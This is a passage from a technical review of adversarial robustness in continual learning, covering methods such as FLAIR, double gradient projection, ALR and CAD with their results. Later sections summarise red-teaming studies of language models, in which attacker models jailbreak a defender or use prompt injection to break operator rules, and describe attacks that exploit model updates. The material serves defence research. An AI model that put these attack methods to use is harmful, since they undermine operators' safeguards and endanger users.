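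An R-BWT near zero is good only if the network was robust to begin with, because a network that never gained much robustness can't lose much. Cho and colleagues tested a method that discourages changes to important weights on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes. The method lost less robustness than plain adversarial training (an R-BWT of −19.7 compared with −39.5), but its final robust accuracy under PGD was also lower (2.8% compared with 4.8%).

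Final accuracy also needs to be compared with the score of a model that remembers only the last task. In Split CIFAR-10, that score is at most 20%, because each of the five tasks supplies a fifth of the test images. Without stored images, plain adversarial training had 16.27% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is what a network would score with about 81% on the last task and 0% on the other four.

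### FLAIR

FLAIR, the method of Cho and colleagues, starts each task with a copy of the previous network and trains on attacked images x′ with three losses:

BCE( new scores of f(x′), y ) + α · BCE( old scores of f(x′), f_old(x′) ) + β · D( Δf, Δf_old )

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The first loss covers only the new classes, so learning the bird class no longer directly lowers the aeroplane score. The second loss, distillation, covers only the old classes. The two losses no longer conflict over the same scores, but both still change the features that all classes share.

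The third loss compares how the attack changes the outputs of the new and old networks. Δf is a network's output for the attacked image minus its output for the clean image, f(x′) − f(x), and D measures how far apart the two networks' Δf values are.

A Taylor expansion shows what this difference contains. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ + ½ δᵀ H(x) δ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes its curvature. Subtracting f(x) leaves

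Δf ≈ ∇f(x) · δ + ½ δᵀ H(x) δ

The difference therefore depends on both gradient and curvature, and training can preserve it without the expensive calculation of H.

For example, suppose an image has one pixel and both networks give it a score of 2 for its class. The old network's score has a slope of 1 and no curvature, while the new one's has a slope of 4 and a curvature of 10. Distillation on the clean image corrects nothing because the scores match. If an attack lowers the pixel by 0.1, the old score changes by −0.1 and the new one by −0.4 + 0.05 = −0.35. The third loss penalises this discrepancy.

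The third loss controls the gradient and curvature only in the direction of the attack, so two networks with equal differences can still respond differently to another change. Without stored images, FLAIR can compare the two networks only on images from the new task.

The comparison nevertheless seems to carry over to old images. Cho and colleagues measured how far the gradients on each old task's test images had moved by the end of training. On Split CIFAR-10 without stored images, the average distance was 1.64 for plain adversarial training, 0.96 for FLAIR without the third loss and 0.58 for full FLAIR.

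FLAIR+ adds RandAugment or AutoAugment, two image augmentation methods that also helped with rare classes. The table gives results on Split CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | Stored images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 19.0% | 16.27% | −72.4 |
| FLAIR | 0 | 43.6% | 17.02% | −22.1 |
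| FLAIR+ | 0 | 44.2% | 20.46% | −24.7 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2,000 | 52.7% | 23.86% | −59.4 |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.8% | 27.65% | −12.1 |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.3% | 30.06% | −12.5 |

Without stored images, FLAIR+ has a robust accuracy only just above 20%, the most a model could reach if it retained a single task. But its clean accuracy is more than twice that limit, so it retains several tasks, and its modest robustness is spread across them.

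Storing 2,000 images improves robustness more than changing the method does. Plain adversarial training with that buffer is more robust than FLAIR+ without one. With only 500 stored images, FLAIR+ had 24.7% robust accuracy and plain adversarial training had 19.3%.

The gains were larger on images of house numbers, where FLAIR+ with 2,000 stored images reached 40.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, versus 18.6% for plain adversarial training. All methods had low robust accuracy on datasets with more classes. FLAIR+ with stored images reached 14.4% on Split CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images.

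### Which parts of FLAIR matter

Cho and colleagues also removed parts of FLAIR in tests on Split CIFAR-10 without stored images:

| Parts used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate new-class loss, no distillation | 22.6% | 9.2% | −53.3 |
| Separate losses with old-class distillation | 40.2% | 15.8% | −28.4 |
| The same, plus the difference loss | 43.6% | 17.0% | −22.1 |
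| The same, plus augmentation (FLAIR+) | 44.2% | 20.5% | −24.7 |
| Difference loss and augmentation only | 43.9% | 19.7% | −25.2 |
| Augmentation only | 19.0% | 16.4% | −72.0 |

The scores for old classes drift when the shared features change, even if they are protected from the classification loss. When distillation preserves what the network learned about the old classes, augmentation adds more robustness than the difference loss does. On its own, augmentation barely helps, because the network learns the fifth task better but still forgets the first four.

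With only the difference loss and augmentation, the method scores within a point of full FLAIR+. The separate losses, meant to resolve the conflict between learning and distillation, therefore add little to the other two parts.

Augmentation also accounts for much of FLAIR+'s lead over other methods. With the same augmentation and 2,000 stored images, an adversarially trained version of LUCIR, an older incremental method, reached 29.8% robust accuracy on Split CIFAR-10. FLAIR+ scored 0.25 points higher, but this difference is too small to mean much because FLAIR+'s results without a buffer varied by up to 0.4 points between runs. FLAIR+ led the best augmented method by 0.8 points on Split CIFAR-100 and by about seven points on house numbers.

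However, LUCIR's R-BWT was −56.5, compared with −12.5 for FLAIR+. Because the two methods had nearly the same final accuracy, LUCIR must have learned each new task more robustly and then lost more of that robustness. FLAIR+ is therefore the better choice where old classes matter as much as recent ones.

### Mixing old and new images

A replay buffer can also help the network maintain the boundary between old and new classes. Task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, is an earlier method that creates extra training images near this boundary:

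1. During each epoch, collect the images that the network misclassifies under attack.
2. Pair a stored image x_o from this collection with a new image x_n from it.
3. Blend them into λx_o + (1 − λ)x_n, with λ between 0.45 and 0.55, and blend their labels in the same proportions.
4. Attack the blended image and train on it along with the ordinary images.

With λ = 0.5, for example, an old picture of a dog and a new picture of a truck become a half-transparent overlay labelled half dog and half truck. Each blend contains one old and one new image, so the method also reduces the imbalance between the small buffer and the large new dataset.

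Bai and colleagues tested TABA on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with replay and distillation | 60.4% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| The same, with ordinary blending (Mixup) | 47.0% | 33.1% | 20.4% |
| The same, with TABA | 66.0% | 38.4% | 19.7% |

TABA improved all three accuracies compared with training without blending. Mixup, which blends any two images in any proportion, had slightly higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack but much lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, TABA raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 10.0% to 11.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

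In a later test, blending did not help. Bai and colleagues had released no code for TABA, so Cho and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on the same CIFAR-10 task. With λ = 0.5, it had 40.5% clean accuracy and 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It did best with λ = 0, which leaves the new image unblended, reaching 59.9% clean accuracy and 24.2% robust accuracy.

Their version may differ from the original in unpublished details. But their baseline, which used replay and distillation without blending, had 25.9% robust accuracy, more than TABA in either paper. The improvement in the original paper may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

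Researchers also disagree about whether images near the boundary are useful in a buffer. Bai and colleagues store images close to the centre of each class and create boundary examples by blending. When they stored some boundary images directly, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.7% to 10.9%. Mi and colleagues exclude boundary images by running ten steps of PGD on each candidate and storing it only if fewer than five steps fool the network. They argue that these images represent their class poorly and encourage the network to overfit to the buffer.

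### Double gradient projection

Privacy rules or storage limits may rule out keeping any old images. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, instead restrict how the weights can change. Their method, double gradient projection, first makes the network robust on each task with a defence that keeps its gradients small. In most of their tests this is input gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. During later tasks, the change ΔW in each layer's weights has to meet two constraints:

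X · ΔW = 0

G · ΔW = 0

X contains that layer's inputs for old images, and G contains the rates at which those inputs change when the pixels change. The first constraint preserves the network's outputs for old images, and the second preserves how sensitive those outputs are to small changes.

For example, suppose a layer has one output and two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂, and an old image produces the inputs 1 and 2. The output is w₁ + 2w₂. Training on a new task would add 1 to both weights, raising this output by 3. Projection removes the part of the change that points along (1, 2) and leaves (0.4, −0.2). The output for the old image then stays the same, since 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.

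But suppose brightening a pixel by one unit raises the first input by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output's sensitivity to that pixel is then w₁, and the projected change still raises w₁ by 0.4. The clean image's score stays the same, but the same attack now moves the score further. The second constraint prevents this by also removing the part of the change that points along (1, 0).

In this tiny layer, only a change of zero meets both constraints, so the layer cannot learn the new task. Real layers have many more inputs, and the method stores only the main directions in X and G, which it finds with a singular value decomposition. Each task still adds directions that later tasks cannot use, so the network gradually becomes less able to learn.

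Ru and colleagues save computation by preserving only the sum of the gradients over all pixels of an image. This weakens the guarantee. If the gradients of two pixels change from 1 and 1 to 5 and −3, the sum is still 2, but an attacker who can move each pixel by ε can change the score by 8ε instead of 2ε.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack after ten tasks, with input gradient regularisation throughout. Ru and colleagues extended gradient projection memory (GPM), which uses only the first constraint.

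| Protection for old tasks | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| GPM | 70.4% | 68.8% | 34.4% |
| Double gradient projection | 81.6% | 81.6% | 36.6% |

The first constraint accounts for most of the improvement. The second adds 11 to 13 points on the two MNIST tests of handwritten digits but only two points on CIFAR-100. Only the CIFAR-100 test adds new classes. The MNIST tests keep the same ten classes and shuffle the pixels or rotate the digits in each new task.

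GEM, a method that stores some old examples, had 75.5% accuracy on Permuted MNIST under PGD but only 12.1% under AutoAttack.

Ru and colleagues used an attack budget of 2/255 for CIFAR-100, a quarter of the usual one. They chose smaller budgets because at the usual strength every method, including their own, lost much of its robustness on a task after learning two or three more. Double gradient projection therefore slows the loss of robustness under weak attacks but has not been shown to prevent it under standard ones.

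The method also gives each task its own first layer, because freezing a shared one made later tasks much harder to learn. On CIFAR-100, each task also has its own final classifier. The user must therefore know which task an image belongs to, and the network chooses among only ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

### Generating separate weights for each task

If the task is known at test time, a system can use different weights for each task. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork generates each task's classifier from a short list of numbers stored for that task. While learning a new task, it must also keep generating nearly the same weights for the old ones.

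The classifiers learn with interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range of each class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within those pixel ranges can change the prediction.

On Split CIFAR-100, SHIELD had 60.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while Ru and colleagues reported 36.6% for double gradient projection. A smaller version of SHIELD, with about as many trainable parameters as Ru and colleagues' network, reached 54.6%. The two papers used different classifiers and training methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the hypernetwork.

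Krukowski and colleagues also give a condition for preserving a guarantee during later training, but it is not sufficient by itself. It requires that the scores for the image change by no more than half the margin between the correct class's lowest possible score and the highest possible score of any other class. This change is measured only on the clean image, and as the two-input layer example showed, a weight change can leave the clean score unchanged and still make it more sensitive to attacks.

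### Using perturbations to align tasks

Adversarial perturbations can also reduce forgetting by bringing the features of different tasks closer together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a three-billion-parameter language model in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. Their method, AdvCL, is unrelated to the contrastive pretraining method of the same name by Fan and colleagues.

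The model learned six tasks in turn: detecting anger in tweets, classifying emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines. Each task had 2,000 training examples. Training updated only a low-rank adapter.

The method perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input text. It adds three losses to ordinary training:

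- Smoothing finds the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. This is ordinary adversarial training applied to embeddings.
- Clipping keeps a running average of the current task's features, its prototype, and penalises examples whose features are too similar to it.
- Alignment finds the perturbation that makes an example's features most similar to the previous task's prototype, then trains the model to give the correct answer for the perturbed example.

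The perturbation for alignment solves

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of cos( h(x + δ), c )

where x is the example's embedding, h gives its features, c is the previous task's prototype and cos is the cosine similarity. An ordinary attack looks for a wrong answer, while this one looks for a path towards the old task. Training on the result teaches the model to solve the new task with features closer to those it already uses.

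The table shows average performance after all six tasks, measured by accuracy for the classification tasks and by overlap with a reference text for the two writing tasks. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best score to its final one. The last two columns are averages over five attacks.

| Training | Performance, clean | Forgetting, clean | Performance, attacked | Forgetting, attacked |
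|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 55.2 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| Smoothing only | 55.9 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| Clipping only | 55.3 | 3.4 | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| Alignment only | 55.4 | 2.2 | 39.3 | 5.1 |
| All three | 56.6 | 1.5 | 44.2 | 2.8 |

Smoothing provides most of the robustness. Alignment adds less on its own but reduces forgetting with and without attacks. Alignment moved the average features of neighbouring tasks only about 4% closer, so it is unclear whether the smaller distance explains the benefit.

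The improvement on clean text is small, given that each task was tested on only 200 examples. Results also varied erratically with the strength of smoothing. Smoothing alone reduced forgetting from 3.4 to 2.7 points at a strength of 0.10, but raised it to 6.0 at 0.15 and reduced it to 1.6 at 0.30. Most of the five attacks changed embeddings directly, which someone who can only type text cannot do, so the robustness figures may not apply to attacks by ordinary users. Together, the three losses increase computation by about 37.5%.

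### What each method has to keep

The methods differ in what they need from earlier tasks and in what they need to know about a test input:

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | Task identity at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Score adjustment (Mi and colleagues) | Images | Not needed |
| TABA | Images and the previous network | Not needed |
| FLAIR | The previous network; images are optional but help | Not needed |
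| Double gradient projection | Main directions for each layer, and separate first layers | Needed |
| SHIELD | A short list of numbers per task, and the previous hypernetwork during training | Needed in the main tests |
| Perturbation-based alignment (Liu and colleagues) | The previous task's prototype | Not needed, but each prompt describes the task |

Results from the two kinds of test are not comparable. On Split CIFAR-100 without stored images, FLAIR+ had 10.2% robust accuracy and double gradient projection had 36.6%. But FLAIR+ chose among 100 classes under perturbations of up to 8/255, while double gradient projection chose among ten under perturbations of up to 2/255. A wildlife camera may photograph any species its model has learned, so only the first kind of test, which includes all the classes, is realistic for it.

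## Adapting a defence to new kinds of attack

New attacks can appear even when the classes stay the same. Slightly bending an image may fool a classifier trained to withstand small changes to each pixel. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a test on a wide range of attacks in which the best defence had 3.3% robust accuracy against the worst attack. They think a single model is unlikely to withstand every future attack, so a defence should include a quick way to update the model.

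### Continual adaptive robustness

The same paper introduced continual adaptive robustness, a goal that sets limits on a model's loss as new attacks appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measure the loss at time t as

L(t) = E [ max over P in K(t) of ℓ( h(P(x)), y ) ]

K(t) is the set of attacks the defender knows at time t, P(x) is the altered input that attack P produces, h is the model in use at that time and ℓ is the loss on one input. Each input therefore counts at its worst known attack. The definition has two limits and a grace period Δt:

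- L(t) ≤ δ_unknown if the defender discovered an attack less than Δt ago
- L(t) ≤ δ_known at all other times

The second limit is stricter. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the limits are 80% and 50%, and the grace period is three days. If a researcher publishes a new attack on Monday, the model must already classify at least 20% of inputs correctly under every known attack, including the new one. By Thursday it must classify at least 50% correctly.

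Retraining from scratch on all known attacks may take longer than the grace period. Fine-tuning the existing model is faster, but it can weaken its resistance to earlier attacks.

### Why fine-tuning weakens old defences

Suppose a linear classifier has two features, and both equal 1 for a positive example. The old attack can lower the first feature by 1.5, and the new attack can lower the second by 1.5. Training against the old attack might give weights of 0.2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. The old attack lowers the score to 0.9, so the example is still classified correctly, but the new attack lowers the score to −0.3.

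Fine-tuning on the new attack might reverse the weights. The score would then be 0.9 under the new attack but −0.3 under the old one. Weights of 1 and 1 would withstand both attacks, with a score of 0.5 under either. But if training uses only the new attack, the reversed weights do better, because they score 0.9 rather than 0.5.

Dai and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks and then fine-tuned it on StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly to distort the image. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they next fine-tuned the network on ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%.

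Unlike forgetting when classes are added, this loss is easy to counter with replay if the defender still has the training images and the old attack's algorithm, because the defender can use them to generate new examples of that attack. But replay takes time, so Dai and colleagues also looked for a way to make the model forget less.

### From a bound to a regulariser

Their method follows from a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. Let x₁ and x₂ be the versions of an image x that the two attacks produce, and let h(x) be the model's list of class scores. If the loss changes by at most M times the distance the scores move, then

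| ℓ(h(x₁), y) − ℓ(h(x₂), y) | ≤ M · ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ M · ( ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x₂) − h(x)‖ )

The second step is the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, here the scores of the clean image. Averaging over n images, and taking the largest movement each attack can cause, gives

L₁ − L₂ ≤ (M/n) Σ [ max over x′ in C₁(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖ + max over x′ in C₂(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖ ] + D

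C₁(xᵢ) and C₂(xᵢ) are the sets of altered images that the two attacks permit. D accounts for the limited number of images and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound holds with high probability if the loss cannot exceed some maximum.

A defender cannot compute the term for an undiscovered attack but can reduce the term for a known one. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the adversarial training loss:

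R = average over i of [ max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ ]

Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) resembles the stability term in TRADES but compares class scores instead of probabilities. To save time, it approximates the maximum difference with a single attack step. Regularised continual robust training uses ALR in initial training and in every later round of fine-tuning.

The bound motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it works, because reducing the movement under a known attack may not reduce it under an unknown one. The bound is also a weak guide to accuracy, since dividing every score by ten would make both distances ten times smaller without changing any prediction.

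### How much the regulariser helps

Dai and colleagues tested ALR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They used 12 attack types, including simulated snow and JPEG distortions, in over 100 combinations. The initial training took 100 epochs, and fine-tuning for each later attack took 10.

The main test introduced ℓ2 attacks first, then StAdv, then ℓ∞ attacks and finally ReColor, which shifts an image's colours. It compared three ways of fine-tuning: using only the newest attack, using one known attack per batch, or using the worst known attack for each image. The second method, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, picks attacks with high error more often. The table shows CIFAR-10 results after the fourth attack. In the third column, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks on it.

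| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of four attacks | Last update | All training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 3.1 hours | 16.1 hours |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 90.5% | 19.2% | 4.2 hours | 27.9 hours |
| One attack per batch | 86.6% | 29.44% | 2.3 hours | 15.7 hours |
| One attack per batch, with ALR | 87.6% | 34.92% | 3.4 hours | 26.9 hours |
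| Worst attack for each image | 83.6% | 36.0% | 8.5 hours | 26.8 hours |
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 37.4% | – | 61.1 hours |

With one attack per batch, ALR improved worst-attack accuracy by 5.48 points. Choosing the worst attack for each image did slightly better without ALR and took the same total time. But ALR does more of the training before deployment, so the last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, which helps when the grace period is short.

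Most of the improvement came from the initial training. When the network had been trained only against ℓ2 attacks, ALR raised its accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% and its accuracy under the worst of the four attacks from 1.2% to 31.3%. Three rounds of updates then added less than four points. The first update, for StAdv, lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 34.0% to 15.4%. Under continual adaptive robustness, a loss like this doesn't count until the defender discovers the attack that exposes it.

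The gain also depends on the order of the attacks. When ℓ∞ came first and ℓ2 last, ALR added only 1.0 point. On ImageNette, with the original order, ALR raised worst-attack accuracy from 36.3% to 42.6%, but training from scratch reached 55.3%. On CIFAR-100, ALR generally did not help.

Dai and colleagues also tested ALR separately in each stage. Using it only in the initial training against ℓ2 attacks raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst of all 12 attacks from 0.1% to only 5.9%. Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise gave a similar 6.2%, but lowered robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 70.0% to 66.7%.

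When used only in fine-tuning, ALR improved worst-attack accuracy for most of the 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack tested on ImageNette, by up to 8.7 points, but it lowered clean accuracy. Random noise worsened results for many pairs, so it is a lower-compute substitute for ALR only in the initial training.

### Learning from ten examples of each attack

All these updates require the new attack's algorithm, but a defender may have only a few images that the attack has altered. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, CAD, that needs ten labelled examples per class for each new attack. CAD leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network to classify attacked images.

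The second network first trains on a full dataset of PGD examples. During this stage, CAD reserves outputs for future attacks and packs the existing classes into tighter clusters, which leaves room for new ones. It then freezes all layers except the last and handles each new attack as follows:

1. Discard the examples that the network already classifies correctly.
2. Add a new set of outputs, one per class, and train the last layer on the remaining examples.
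3. Store one prototype (average features) per class for this attack, to use in later updates in place of the images.

With ten classes, a cat might be class 3, and a cat altered by the second new attack would be class 23. At test time CAD divides the class number by ten and keeps only the remainder, so both count as cats. A small third network estimates whether an image is clean or attacked and weights the two classifiers' outputs accordingly.

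Wang and colleagues tested CAD on CIFAR-10 against PGD and then eight other attacks, using several norms. Its average accuracy over all attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2%, while the best few-shot continual learning method ended at 75.3%. A version of CAD with plentiful examples and a separate network for each attack kept 95.2%, so the limits on examples and memory lowered accuracy by 17 points.

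Each part of CAD helped in a shorter test with three new attacks. Average accuracy was 85.3% with the full method, 78.5% without the prototypes and 71.8% without the reserved space. Without the original classifier, clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 55.9%.

These figures are not comparable with the robust accuracies of adversarially trained models, because the attacker knows the original classifier's architecture and training data but does not know that CAD exists. An attacker who knew about CAD could target the second network or cause the third to rely on the wrong classifier. Wang and colleagues did not report such an adaptive attack in their main tests.

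In another test, on 100 ImageNet classes, CAD had at least 81.9% accuracy under each of nine attacks. But all nine were ℓ∞ attacks that differed mainly in how they searched for a harmful change. A model truly robust to ℓ∞ attacks would not need updating for any of them, so this test gives little evidence of how well CAD adapts to new kinds of change.

### Replay without stored data

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, assume that the defender has plenty of images altered by the new attack but can no longer use the earlier data. Their method, AIR, uses distillation on substitutes for the old examples, which it makes from the new ones in two ways:

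- Isotropic pseudo-replay adds random noise to an attacked image, then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. This disrupts the attack's pattern but leaves the object recognisable.
- Anisotropic pseudo-replay blends two attacked images, giving each between 30% and 70% of the weight.

While it trains on the new attack, the new network also learns to match the old one's predictions on both kinds of image. The idea is that all attacked versions of an image lie close to the original, so agreement near the new versions should carry over to the old versions. For blends, AIR uses the old network's prediction for the blended image, because averaging its predictions for the two separate images sometimes made training collapse. A further loss term penalises the new network for giving different predictions for an attacked image and its noisy copy.

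The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Joint training uses both attacks at once.

| Order of attacks | Training | Accuracy under old attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, then PGD | Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 35.2% |
| FGSM, then PGD | AIR | 53.4% | 44.1% |
| FGSM, then PGD | Joint training | 49.8% | 42.6% |
| PGD, then FGSM | Plain fine-tuning | 17.1% | 60.2% |
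| PGD, then FGSM | AIR | 43.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, then FGSM | Joint training | 42.6% | 49.8% |

AIR prevented most of the loss and even beat joint training. This may be because it prevents gradient masking, rather than because it improves the network's memory. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, so a network with 60.2% accuracy under FGSM and 17.1% under PGD probably has masked gradients, which training on a single-step attack can cause. AIR's noisy copies and blends may prevent this by making predictions change more smoothly, and Zhou and Hua suggest that AIR adds a smoothness constraint. They didn't test with AutoAttack, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

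Krukowski and colleagues point out that AIR has also been tested only on short sequences of two or three tasks, so it may not hold up over longer ones.

Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, argue that AIR may fail when attacks differ greatly, and that sharing all parameters between attacks causes forgetting. Their method, DDeR, adds several low-rank adapters to a frozen CLIP model and, for each attack, learns a separate rule for combining them. Another network picks the rule for each test image. To train this network without old images, DDeR stores the mean and spread of each earlier attack's features and draws artificial features from them.

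After seven attacks in sequence on ImageNet, DDeR's accuracy was between 60.7% and 64.1% under each attack, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for SSEAT, a method that stores old examples. The attacks were general-purpose, so this test doesn't show whether an attacker could fool the network that picks the rule.

### Language models

Attackers of language models write messages instead of changing pixels, and they can keep inventing new strategies. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), trains two models against each other. An attacker model, given strategies from published research, tries to make a defender model comply with harmful requests and trains on its successes. The defender then learns to refuse the messages that worked. Each round of defence training restarts from the original defender to limit forgetting.

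Before the first defence update, the attacker succeeded on 73% of 100 test requests, with eight attempts at each. Nearly all of the defence's improvement came in the first of two rounds, which cut this rate to 4%. The attacker then improved to 9%, and the second round lowered this only to 7%, a difference of two requests.

The defender's average score on ordinary tasks hardly changed. But one published attack not used in training still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 100%. Two rounds are also too few to show that the process can continue indefinitely.

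In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which a user sends a message meant to make a model break its operator's rules. An attacker model had three attempts per scenario and adjusted its messages after each failure. The defender, an eight-billion-parameter model, faced 100 scenarios in sequence. It learned either through updates to a low-rank adapter or from a prompt that included feedback on earlier attacks.

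| Method | Attacks resisted at the end | Attacks resisted in later, unseen scenarios | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – | – |
| In-context examples | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| Weight updates, PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model receives the feedback on an answer, and the defender learns to match the copy's predictions. The other two methods train the defender mainly on whether an answer passed. The final scores include scenarios the defender trained on, so the third column better measures how well the defender handles new attacks.

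At the end, the in-context examples did no better than no adaptation. Fallah and colleagues suggest that the attacker needs to find only one broken rule, while the defender has to follow every rule in combinations that earlier examples may not cover.

Reusing old interactions also raised the final score with self-distillation, from 45.3% when the system discarded each interaction after one update to 75.2% when it kept them for up to 50 updates.

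### How the defender learns of a new attack

Each defence relies on some signal to start an update:

| Defence | What starts an update | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised continual robust training | Someone discovers a new attack | The attack's algorithm |
| CAD | Enough attack examples have accumulated | Altered images with correct labels |
| AIR | The defender is told that the attack has changed | A labelled training set of attacked images, and the attack's identity in training and testing |
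| DDeR | The defender is told that the attack has changed | A labelled training set of attacked images, and the attack's identity in training only |
| Lifelong safety alignment | The defence's own attacker finds messages that work | Models that judge whether an answer is harmful |
| Online learning against prompt injection | New interactions arrive | An automatic check of whether each answer follows the rules |

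The two language-model methods do not need to detect a change of attack, but they depend on judging answers correctly. A rule such as "never reveal the codeword" can be checked automatically, but vaguer rules are harder to check. Lifelong safety alignment prepares a model only for attacks that its own attacker can generate.

For image classifiers, the hardest case is an attacker who uses a new method without publishing it. The defender then sees only the altered inputs, not the algorithm that produced them. Dai and colleagues call the ability to recover from such an attack "adversarial resilience". CAD comes closest to achieving it, but relies on web crawlers, security staff or users to find altered images and on someone to label them correctly. Dai and colleagues say that regularised training would need a monitoring system to detect and reconstruct the unknown attack, which they leave to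 future work.

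## Attacks that exploit sequential training

Updating a model lets it learn new classes and resist new attacks, but it also exposes the model to attacks that exploit the updates. An attacker who has an earlier version can use it to design adversarial examples for the current one. By influencing the update data, an attacker can also make the model forget old classes or keep it from learning new ones.

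### Adversarial examples from earlier versions

An attacker may have an old copy of a model because the developer published it or installed it on devices. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, which are usually less alike than successive versions of one network.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, measured this on Split CIFAR-100, with ten stages of ten classes. They trained networks with four replay methods and no adversarial defence, then attacked each final network with adversarial examples made on its earlier versions, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives the success rate among images the final network classifies correctly without an attack.

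| Training method | PGD, made on first version | PGD, made on final version | AutoAttack, made on first version | AutoAttack, made on final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.2% | 89.1% | 64.8% | 92.8% |
| GDumb | 70.6% | 94.4% | 11.0% | 96.8% |
| ER-ACE | 84.0% | 82.1% | 44.3% | 86.2% |
| ER-AML | 73.6% | 78.3% | 27.3% | 83.5% |

PGD examples made on the first version of the network still succeeded at least 70% of the time after nine updates. AutoAttack examples transferred less well, probably because AutoAttack stops as soon as it fools the network it is attacking. Its examples therefore lie just across that network's decision boundary, and a small shift in the boundary makes them harmless.

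The columns cover different sets of images. Examples made on the first version come from the ten classes it was trained on, while examples made on the final version come from all 100. The final network has partly forgotten the oldest classes, which may make their images easier to attack. This could explain why ER-ACE's old PGD examples were slightly more effective than its new ones.

Kim and Lee give two reasons for the transfer. Versions closer to the final one had more similar weights and features, and their examples transferred better. Networks also became more fragile as they learned more classes. With iCaRL, examples made at stage 4 fooled the stage 5 network 94.1% of the time, while examples made at stage 5 fooled the stage 4 network 84.3% of the time. Similarity alone would not produce this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

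However, the evidence for both reasons comes from Split MNIST, where the results look wrong. With full access to the final network and a budget of 0.3, AutoAttack succeeded on only 15% to 19% of digits for three of the four methods. Undefended networks normally fail on almost every digit at this budget, and the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues did so at a smaller one.

Kim and Lee also tested TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+, the defences for learning new classes described earlier. All three lowered the attacks' success rates on Split CIFAR-100, but single-step examples made with the model from one stage earlier still succeeded nearly half the time. These defences also provide little robustness against direct attacks on this dataset, so the result doesn't show that they are especially vulnerable to examples made with earlier versions of the model.

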